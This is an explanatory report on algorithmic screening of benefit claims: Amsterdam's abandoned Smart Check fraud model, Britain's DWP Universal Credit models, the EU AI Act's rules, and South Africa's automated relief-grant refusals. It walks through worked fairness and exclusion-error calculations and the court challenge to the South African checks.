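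Planting errors would test more directly whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations, as it would for the social workers who check AI drafts in Britain. CMS could add made-up requests that clearly meet Medicare's rules, each with a recommendation to refuse. If reviewers approved 45 of 50, they would have caught 90% of the errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. CMS should also add some requests that should be refused, because otherwise a reviewer who approved everything would get a perfect score.

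None of these checks measures how much the AI's recommendation influences reviewers, a problem that also affected the agreement rates in Utah's prescription pilot. CMS could measure this by giving old cases to two randomly chosen groups of clinicians and showing the AI's recommendation to only one group. By the standard formula, about 1,400 reviews in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 30% without the recommendation to 35% with it. If the cases came from the blind audit, CMS would also know whether the extra refusals were right.

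## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare fraud model

Unlike the companies in the Medicare programme, which review every request they receive, a welfare office investigates only some applicants and has to choose which ones. In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to make that choice. The city tested the model for bias, corrected the bias it found, tried the model on live applications in 2023, and then abandoned it.

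In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports published an investigation of the model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) contains the main article, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the calculations. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back the totals.

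### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. This can delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people", said Harry Bodaar, one of its welfare advisers.

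Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. Catching a mistake early can also spare people from repaying money later. The city projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. It also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one over childcare benefits, in which the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud after using an algorithm to build risk profiles.

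Smart Check used 15 data points, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts such as postcodes, which can suggest a person's ethnic group. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which mainly scores each data point separately and adds up the scores, so staff could see which facts had raised an applicant's risk. Applications with a risk score above 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1, went to investigators.

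A flag could not refuse anyone a benefit, unlike the automated checks on South Africa's relief grant. According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one investigator first checked whether the flag was reasonable, a second carried out the investigation, and an employee from another department made the decision. Staff also had training and instructions meant to limit automation bias.

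### Learning from people already under suspicion

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the people in this data were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on welfare. The city admitted that the label was partly a matter of opinion, and the label did not mean that a person had committed fraud.

Training on past investigations also creates the problem of selective labels, where the truth is known only for claims someone chose to investigate. In this invented example, caseworkers investigate group A on slight suspicion but group B only on strong evidence.

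| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with serious errors | 100 | 100 |
| Investigations | 200 | 50 |
| Errors found | 40 | 30 |
| Share of investigations that found an error | 20% | 60% |
| Errors that nobody found | 60 | 70 |

The groups are equally honest, but a model trained on the 250 investigations would learn that people in group B are three times as risky. If the developers counted everyone without an investigation as honest, group A would look worse, with errors in 4% of applications compared with 3% in group B. The developers could not calculate which result is right from the old files, because the other 130 errors are not in them.

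The remedy is to check some cases at random. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does this to estimate how much it overpays. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), random samples covered benefits that make up 91% of the DWP's spending in 2025-26, and overpayments came to 8.5% of spending on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Random checks also have a drawback, because they subject people to scrutiny when nothing about their claim is suspicious.

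### The bias found before launch

In May 2022 the city ran the first version on applications from the previous year. Investigators then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

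The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few developers do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

Selective labels might explain the reversal. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing, and the model would have learned to rate Dutch people as lower risk. The figures published by Lighthouse Reports fit this explanation, since they imply that 47% of the Dutch people in the data were worth investigating, compared with 60% of the others. But the others may really have made more mistakes in their applications, and the data cannot show whether they did.

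Whether the first version was unfair, and to whom, depends on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged people, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged people, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate: wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

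The model treated non-Dutch people worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch people worse on the fourth because a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake. The false discovery rate is 100% minus the positive predictive value.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also easier to calculate, because the city only needs to know the truth about people the model flagged, whom investigators will check anyway. To calculate a false positive rate, the city would also have to know how many of the people it never investigated had done nothing wrong.

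### Why a model can't be fair by every measure

Suppose that 10% of one group and 20% of another have done something wrong. A model catches 60% of the wrongdoers in each group, and half of its flags in each group are correct. It seems to treat the groups identically.

| Per 1,000 people | Group with 10% wrongdoing | Group with 20% wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| People who did something wrong | 100 | 200 |
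| Caught (60%) | 60 | 120 |
| All flags, if half are correct | 120 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| People who did nothing wrong | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 60 ÷ 900 = 6.7% | 120 ÷ 800 = 15% |

An innocent person in the second group is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. There are two reasons for this. The model has to flag more people to catch the same share of a larger number of wrongdoers, and half of those flags are wrong. The group also has fewer innocent people to share the wrong flags. In general:

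false positive rate = s × [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v]

Here p is the share of the group that did something wrong, s is the model's sensitivity (60% in this example), and v is its positive predictive value (50%). If s and v are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ unless the model never flags anyone wrongly.

The developers could lower the second group's rate to 6.7%, but only by giving up one of the other equalities. If the model still caught 60% of the wrongdoing in that group, 69% of its flags there would have to be correct, so a flag would be stronger evidence of wrongdoing in that group than in the first. If half of its flags there were still correct, the model could catch only 27% of the group's wrongdoing, and people in the first group could complain that the second group was getting away with more.

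Better predictions can reduce several kinds of unfairness together, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in arguing that narrowing the gap on one measure always widens it on another. In this example, a model that caught all the wrongdoing and flagged nobody wrongly would close the gap in false positive rates, keep the other two measures equal, and narrow the gap in the share of people flagged from 12 percentage points to 10. But no model is perfect, so as long as the groups differ in how often people do something wrong, a city still has to decide which inequality it considers worst.

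### Reweighting the data

To correct the first version, the developers changed how much each past investigation counted in training. Suppose the data contained 100 people with a Western nationality and 100 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 40 and 60 respectively were worth investigating. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83 would bring both totals to 50. Among the people not worth investigating, each Western person would count as 0.83 and each non-Western person as 1.25, which would also bring both totals to 50. In the weighted data, nationality would no longer be correlated with being worth investigating, so the model would have less reason to penalise characteristics associated with nationality.

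This worked on the old applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as expected from the formula. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that disparity grew too. The city had not looked at parents in its own bias analysis.

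Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment on average could still hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women. Testers could check each combination of characteristics, but each added characteristic leaves fewer people in each group to compare.

### Conflicting accounts of the pilot

In spring 2023 the city began using Smart Check on new applications, and nearly 1,600 went through it. The summary of the final evaluation on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives no figures and is much more favourable than the journalists' account.

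| | City's evaluation, as summarised | Journalists' investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the right applications | Appeared better than the old method | No better than caseworkers |
| Unnecessary investigations | Fewer false positives | More investigations, with hardly any change in the share that were justified |
| Bias | Inconclusive | Women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch people more likely than others |

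The second row is a real contradiction. If investigations rise and the share that are justified stays the same, the number of people wrongly investigated must also rise. The city may have used a different baseline or definition. The journalists' version is more convincing because Lighthouse Reports published its code and the totals behind it.

It is also unclear what anyone could compare the model with. Lighthouse Reports writes that Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but according to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed the same applications. If caseworkers did not screen the applications independently, the only possible comparison was with an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

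More than half of the people in the training data were worth investigating, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for live use and led to the excess investigations. The city could have raised the threshold. The new bias is harder to explain because it reversed the first version's bias, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

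Chance may partly explain why Smart Check wrongly flagged more women than men. Suppose it wrongly flagged 200 of the 1,600 applicants, and that half of all applicants were women. A gap of 22% would then mean that about 110 women and 90 men were wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The journalists also had results for eight characteristics, which made it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance. So the city had some reason to call its bias analysis inconclusive.

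An inconclusive test doesn't show that the model is fair. Even if Smart Check treated women and men exactly alike, the city would have needed about 300 wrongly flagged people to rule out a gap of 25% or more. To run that test, the city would have had to put each of them through an investigation, or at least a check by an investigator.

### The objection to the purpose

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The team had hoped for about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

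In March 2022, before the first bias results, the Participation Council had told the city to stop the experiment. The council advised the city on behalf of benefit recipients, and its 15 members included recipients and their advocates. They objected to some of the variables, and the city removed age and several others. But their main objection was that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens". They wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate.

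A bias test can't resolve that objection, because even an unbiased model would treat every applicant as a possible suspect. According to the journalists, the model led to more investigations. If it had led to fewer, the city could reasonably have replied that caseworkers already screened every application, so the model added little intrusion and might reduce home visits.

Stopping the pilot also left the old bias in place. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, agreed that the caseworkers' process was discriminatory too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the decision a return to a process with its own biases. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied.

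### What benefit recipients think of automated decisions

The council's distrust was not unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting, for example, eight weeks for a human decision and getting a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongly refusing a benefit. Many accepted a small loss of accuracy for a faster decision, but benefit recipients were significantly less willing to.

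The researchers also asked each group to predict the other's answers. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how far recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate predictions. Officials who rely on their own intuition or on national polls could make the same mistake. About 20% of the American sample received benefits, so its average answer mostly reflects people whom the decisions would not affect.

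Telling participants that they could appeal to a human official raised trust only slightly. A right of appeal can still correct a wrong decision, whether or not it makes people trust the system. The choices were hypothetical and concerned AI that decides claims. People might object less to a model like Smart Check because it only chose whom to investigate, or more because it was used to look for wrongdoing.

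### Britain's models for Universal Credit

Britain is now trying something similar on claims that are already being paid. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to review. The department says staff will make all the decisions, but researchers warn that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

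A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the figures. The reply is compatible with the new test because a review checks whether a claim is correct and is not formally a fraud investigation, though a claimant asked to prove their circumstances might not notice the difference.

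The best evidence on how the department tests such models comes from an older model, which has assessed requests for Universal Credit advances since 2021. An advance is a repayable sum for people waiting for their first regular payment. The model sends high-risk requests to staff, who approve or refuse them. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an internal analysis had found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), published that July, is a fuller analysis covering the year to March 2025.

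The table shows how likely the model was to refer each group, and how likely staff were to refuse a request the model had referred. Both figures are relative to the comparison group, so 2 means twice as likely.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
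| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department considers a result good when the groups referred more often also have a higher share of correct referrals. The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, but its referrals of them were no more likely to be right. Non-UK nationals were about 2.3 times as likely to be wrongly referred, which is clearly unfair by Amsterdam's chosen measure. People aged 55 to 65 were more than 2.8 times as likely to be wrongly referred as those aged 35 to 44. The department decided to retrain the model because of these results.

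The department's own standard is too lenient in other cases. It counted the result for couples as good because both figures were below 1. But staff refused referred requests from couples only about a quarter as often as those from single claimants, which suggests that the model was flagging couples on much weaker grounds.

The test has some strengths. Staff also receive a random sample of requests that the model rated as low risk, which partly solves the problem of selective labels. They don't see the risk rating or know that a model made the referral, so they can't defer to it. Referred requests were about three times as likely to be fraudulent as randomly chosen ones. When staff approved a referred request, the typical delay was one day. That is a much smaller burden than an Amsterdam investigation, though a day can matter to someone with no money.

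The benefits are also small. In a December 2025 letter to MPs, DWP put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the department did not say whether the savings exceeded the model's cost.

The largest gap in the analysis is that age was the only legally protected characteristic it covered, because too few of the people referred had answered the optional questions about matters such as ethnicity. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". In August 2026 the IMA, the official monitor of European citizens' rights in Britain, said in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it had seen classified information and was satisfied that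 nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This is only partly reassuring, because Smart Check did not use nationality either, and its first version still wrongly flagged foreigners more often.

The department could ask a random sample of claimants for the missing information and guarantee that their answers would not affect their claims. It could then publish the new review model's false positive rate for each group, along with the two figures it reports now.

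### The European Union's rules from December 2027

The European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The Act's exemption for preparatory work does not cover listed systems that profile individuals, so a city probably could not avoid this classification by arguing that a model like Smart Check only does preparatory work for an official's decision.

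The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage known risks, examine their training data for bias, test for accuracy and keep technical documentation. They must also design the systems to log their operation and allow human oversight. Public bodies must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, assign trained people to supervise it and tell those affected that they are using it. People can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Under certain conditions, developers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, which would help fill the gap in Britain's analysis if the Act applied there.

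Amsterdam did much of this voluntarily, including the rights assessment and the public register entry. The Act requires developers to look for bias but does not define how equal the results must be, so the city would still have had to choose its own fairness measure. The Act also leaves it to the authorities to decide whether to profile applicants at all, which was the Participation Council's question.

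These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes welfare, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both dates.

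## Automated refusals of South Africa's relief grant

The models in Amsterdam and Britain only picked out cases for staff to examine. In South Africa, software decides each month which of about 17 million applicants get the Social Relief of Distress grant of R370 (about $23). In January 2025 a High Court judge ruled the checks behind these decisions unlawful. The government appealed, and the checks are still in use.

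### How the software decides

The government introduced the grant in May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for people aged 18 to 59 with little or no income. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) runs it. *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The researchers belong to the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank that helped bring the court case, so they are not neutral.

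People apply online, in English. Each month, software compares their details with government databases, such as the registers for unemployment insurance and student aid. It also checks with their bank how much money came into their account that month. If the total is more than R624, the software refuses the grant.

That threshold originally matched the food poverty line, the monthly cost of enough food for one adult. The line has since risen to R855, according to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), but the threshold has not changed. As a result, someone with R700 a month can't afford enough food but doesn't qualify for the grant.

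A refused applicant can appeal online within 90 days. An independent tribunal decides the appeal, but the regulations forbid new evidence, so in practice the appeal repeats the same automated checks.

As far as the published descriptions show, all these checks are fixed rules, such as whether a person is on a register or whether their deposits exceed R624. Machine learning may play a part in detecting fraud. SASSA gives some people a fraud risk score based partly on data from banks, but it has not published the method, so the score could come from a trained model or a list of rules. A high score leads to a face recognition check on a phone, which normally relies on machine learning. People with the older green identity book often can't complete this check, apparently because the state has no digital photograph of them. A new identity card costs R140, more than a third of a month's grant.

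### Money that belongs to someone else

Suppose a woman has a regular cleaning job that pays R250 a month. Her mother sews clothes for members of her church, who pay into the daughter's account. A sister also sends the woman money for transport to a job interview. The amounts in this example are invented, but people in Howson and colleagues' survey described payments like those from the church members and the sister.

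| Deposit | Amount | Counted by the bank check | Counted under the court's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning wages | R250 | R250 | R250 |
| Payments for her mother's sewing | R400 | R400 | R0 |
| Sister's gift | R100 | R100 | R0 |
| Total | R750 | R750 | R250 |

The software refuses the grant because it wrongly treats deposits as income, and R750 is more than R624. A programmer testing the code would find nothing wrong, because the bank's record is accurate and the addition is correct. If the daughter passes the R400 on to her mother's account, the software counts it again when the mother applies.

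An appeal would produce the same total. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the government's lawyer argued that refused applicants can correct their details in the relevant database. That might help a man who is still on an employment register months after losing his job, but it would not help this woman, because no database records whom the sewing money was for.

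The survey suggests that such cases are common among people who fail the bank check. These respondents described 230 payments, of which only 31 were for work. Another 51 were money held for someone else, and 109 were one-off donations, many possibly from the same household. These descriptions are self-reported, and respondents had a reason to describe the money favourably. The evidence of database errors is harder to dismiss. In an average month, about 13 respondents were refused because they were on the student aid register, though nobody in the survey reported receiving student aid.

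### Applications, refusals and appeals

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from the court judgment, and those for 2024 from Howson and colleagues.

| Period | Applications | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |
| Mid-2024 | 17.1 million | 8.6 million | 50% |

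The number of recipients fell sharply in 2022. Applications halved that April because the government made everyone reapply and set an income limit of R350, which it later raised to R624, but the share that SASSA approved hardly changed. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley instead blames the new digital process for the fall in recipients. The approval rate has fallen since the bank checks began in June 2022, which could mean more wrong refusals or more applications from people who don't qualify.

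Appeal results don't show whether the refusals were correct, because an appeal that repeats the original check will usually fail either way. In the 2023/24 financial year, people lodged about 10 million appeals and 98% failed, which an official told The Citizen was a result of better data validation. Between June and October 2022, people lodged 0.5 to 1.5 million appeals a month against refusals based on the bank check, and every one failed. These figures are even less informative than Medicare's overturn rates, because in a Medicare appeal a doctor can at least send a missing scan.

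### Estimating exclusion error

Exclusion error means refusing a benefit to someone who is entitled to it. Howson and colleagues use a broader measure that also counts eligible people who never apply or whose approved grant never arrives:

exclusion error = 1 − (eligible people who receive the grant ÷ all eligible people)

SASSA knows how many people it pays, but nobody has a list of everyone who qualifies. Researchers have estimated how many people qualify by adjusting a 2014/15 household survey for changes in population, income and unemployment. The table compares three estimates with the 8.6 million people approved and the roughly 7.5 million paid in 2024. It assumes everyone approved or paid was eligible.

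| People eligible | Origin of the estimate | Not approved | Not paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | Updated household survey | 46% | 53% |
| 16.7 million | Government's expert panel | 49% | 55% |
| 18.3 million | Minister's speeches, method unknown | 53% | 59% |

The true exclusion error is higher than estimated if some recipients don't qualify, and lower if inflation has pushed many people's incomes above the frozen threshold. The conclusion that about half of eligible people miss out is plausible, but it rests on a survey more than ten years old.

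A 2021 report by a University of Cape Town research unit and a Treasury team estimated that the database checks alone were wrongly refusing 4.5 million of 13 million eligible applicants, a false rejection rate of 35%. Officials had told the researchers that the employment data were one to two years old, which matters because South Africans often move in and out of work. Counsel for the Institute for Economic Justice told the appeal court in 2026 that the error could be as high as 33%, a figure that probably goes back to research from the same period. Since that research, SASSA has added the bank check and says it updates the databases more often, so neither figure describes the present system.

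Howson and colleagues' own survey covered 900 people below the poverty line who had missed at least one payment between December 2023 and February 2024. In an average month, 76% met the criteria. The Institute for Economic Justice's *Understanding the systemic barriers to social assistance* gives 89.7% as the share of exclusions that were erroneous, but the underlying numbers show that it is the share of eligible respondents who went unpaid. Neither percentage applies to the whole country, because the researchers sought out people who had missed a payment. They found 71% of them through online platforms, mainly Facebook, and campaign groups recruited others, so people without internet access were probably underrepresented.

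A better estimate would measure each step separately:

exclusion error = 1 − (a × b × c)

Let a be the share of eligible people who apply, b the share of these applicants whom SASSA approves, and c the share of approved applicants whom it pays. Suppose a is 90%, b is 60% and c is 88%. Then 52% of eligible people go without the grant. If better checks raised b to 95%, 25% would still go without, mostly because of the other two steps.

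SASSA could measure *c* from its own records, which showed that 10% to 15.5% of approved people went unpaid each month in mid-2023. Measuring *a* requires a household survey that reaches people offline. To measure *b*, interviewers could visit a random sample of applicants and ask what each deposit was for. If 400 of 1,000 refused applicants turned out to be eligible, the true share among all refused applicants would be about 37% to 43%. Of the 8.5 million refusals each month, 3.1 to 3.7 million would then be wrong.

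### The High Court case

The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, went to court in July 2023. Their evidence included statements from 79 grant applicants, some of whom described refusals based on outdated records or on money that was not theirs. The government did not dispute this evidence, according to Judge Leonard Twala (2025) in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and SASSA's own reports had called the bank check a blunt instrument.

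Twala agreed with the government that public money needs safeguards and that officials may ask applicants how they support themselves. But he found the checks unreasonable because SASSA kept using them even though it knew they refused eligible people. He also concluded that their real purpose was to save money by reducing the number of recipients. His main orders were as follows.

| Part of the system | Order |
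|---|---|
| Applications | People must also be able to apply at SASSA's offices |
| Income | Only regular money from work, business or investments counts |
| Financial support | Only regular money that the person has a legal right to receive counts |
| Database and bank checks | The regulations that authorise them are invalid |
| Appeals | Applicants may submit new evidence |
| Budget limit | SASSA may not withhold approved grants because the year's money has run out |
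| Late payments | SASSA must produce a plan within four months |
| Grant and threshold | The minister must produce a plan to raise both within four months |

The definition of financial support solves the sewing problem, but it also lets someone qualify who receives R3,000 every month from a brother with no legal duty to send it. The Treasury had warned that ignoring large gifts and loans would lead to absurd results, and this case supports the warning.

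### Cost, fraud and the appeal

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the Treasury's lawyer put the cost of the changes at R93 billion to R139 billion a year, but Roberts gives the upper figure as R109 billion. Both estimates cover a higher grant and a higher threshold, so neither is the cost of correcting the checks.

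If 16 to 18.3 million people qualify and 7.5 million get paid, paying the rest R370 a month would cost roughly R38 billion to R48 billion a year. This is far less than the Treasury's figure, but it would more than double spending on the grant. The institute's lawyer replied that if the government can't afford to pay everyone who qualifies, it should change the criteria openly instead of refusing people who meet them. This is the stronger argument, because voters can see and dispute a lower income threshold, while an applicant can't easily detect errors in a database.

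The government also defended the checks as protection against fraud and said no other method proves income as reliably. The High Court judgment contains no figure for how much fraud the checks prevent. The government's other lawyer conceded that outdated databases wrongly exclude people, but warned that having humans decide 15 million cases would cause "administrative paralysis".

Staff could decide the appeals and leave most of the 15 million cases to software. If they spent ten minutes on each of the roughly one million appeals a month, they would need about 167,000 hours a month. That is the work of around 1,000 full-time employees and would be a large expense.

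The court had not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has extended the grant until March 2028 and is waiting for the ruling before it completes a permanent replacement.

### What a court can examine and what it can't measure

A technical test compares a system's decisions with the correct ones, so someone must first define "correct". SASSA's bank check could score 100% if testers counted every deposit as income, but many of the same decisions were wrong under the High Court's interpretation of what the law meant by income.

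A court can also consider people who never appear in the data. If someone can't apply because they have no phone, SASSA's records won't show a wrong refusal, and a test on past applications would miss them. At the appeal hearing, Judge Pieter Meyer asked why people too poor to buy a phone could not get help at SASSA's offices. The government pointed to self-service kiosks there, but the institute's lawyer said only some offices had them.

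Fair procedure matters even when a refusal is correct. The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the appeal as an outside adviser to the court, argued that applicants need "individualised, intelligible reasons". In the worked example, these reasons would list the three deposits so the woman could see which ones to challenge. She would also need the right to submit evidence, such as a letter from her mother's customers. The government conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow.

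But the court could not measure how often the checks fail. The 79 statements could show that errors happen and how, but not whether they affect 5% or 50% of refusals. Twala did not commission an audit, and the 35% estimate he was given predated the bank check. He also criticised the government for budgeting for 10.5 million recipients when, he said, 18.3 million people qualified. The 10.5 million figure was out of date, since the budget had already fallen to cover about 8 million, and the source of the 18.3 million figure is unknown.

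The court also did not test what would replace the checks. Without them, SASSA would rely on an applicant's declaration and a questionnaire. This would probably reduce wrong refusals and increase wrong payments, but nobody knows by how much. The applicants had offered a more cautious alternative, under which SASSA would ignore the bank results until it had fixed the faults and reported back to the court. SASSA could still run a trial that lets a random group of refused applicants explain their deposits to an official, and count how many then qualify.

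The courts have also been slow, and more than three years after the case began, SASSA still runs the disputed checks every month. The Institute for Economic Justice says the Treasury is using budget conditions to push SASSA into applying similar checks to grants for children, disabled people and older people before the appeal court has ruled.
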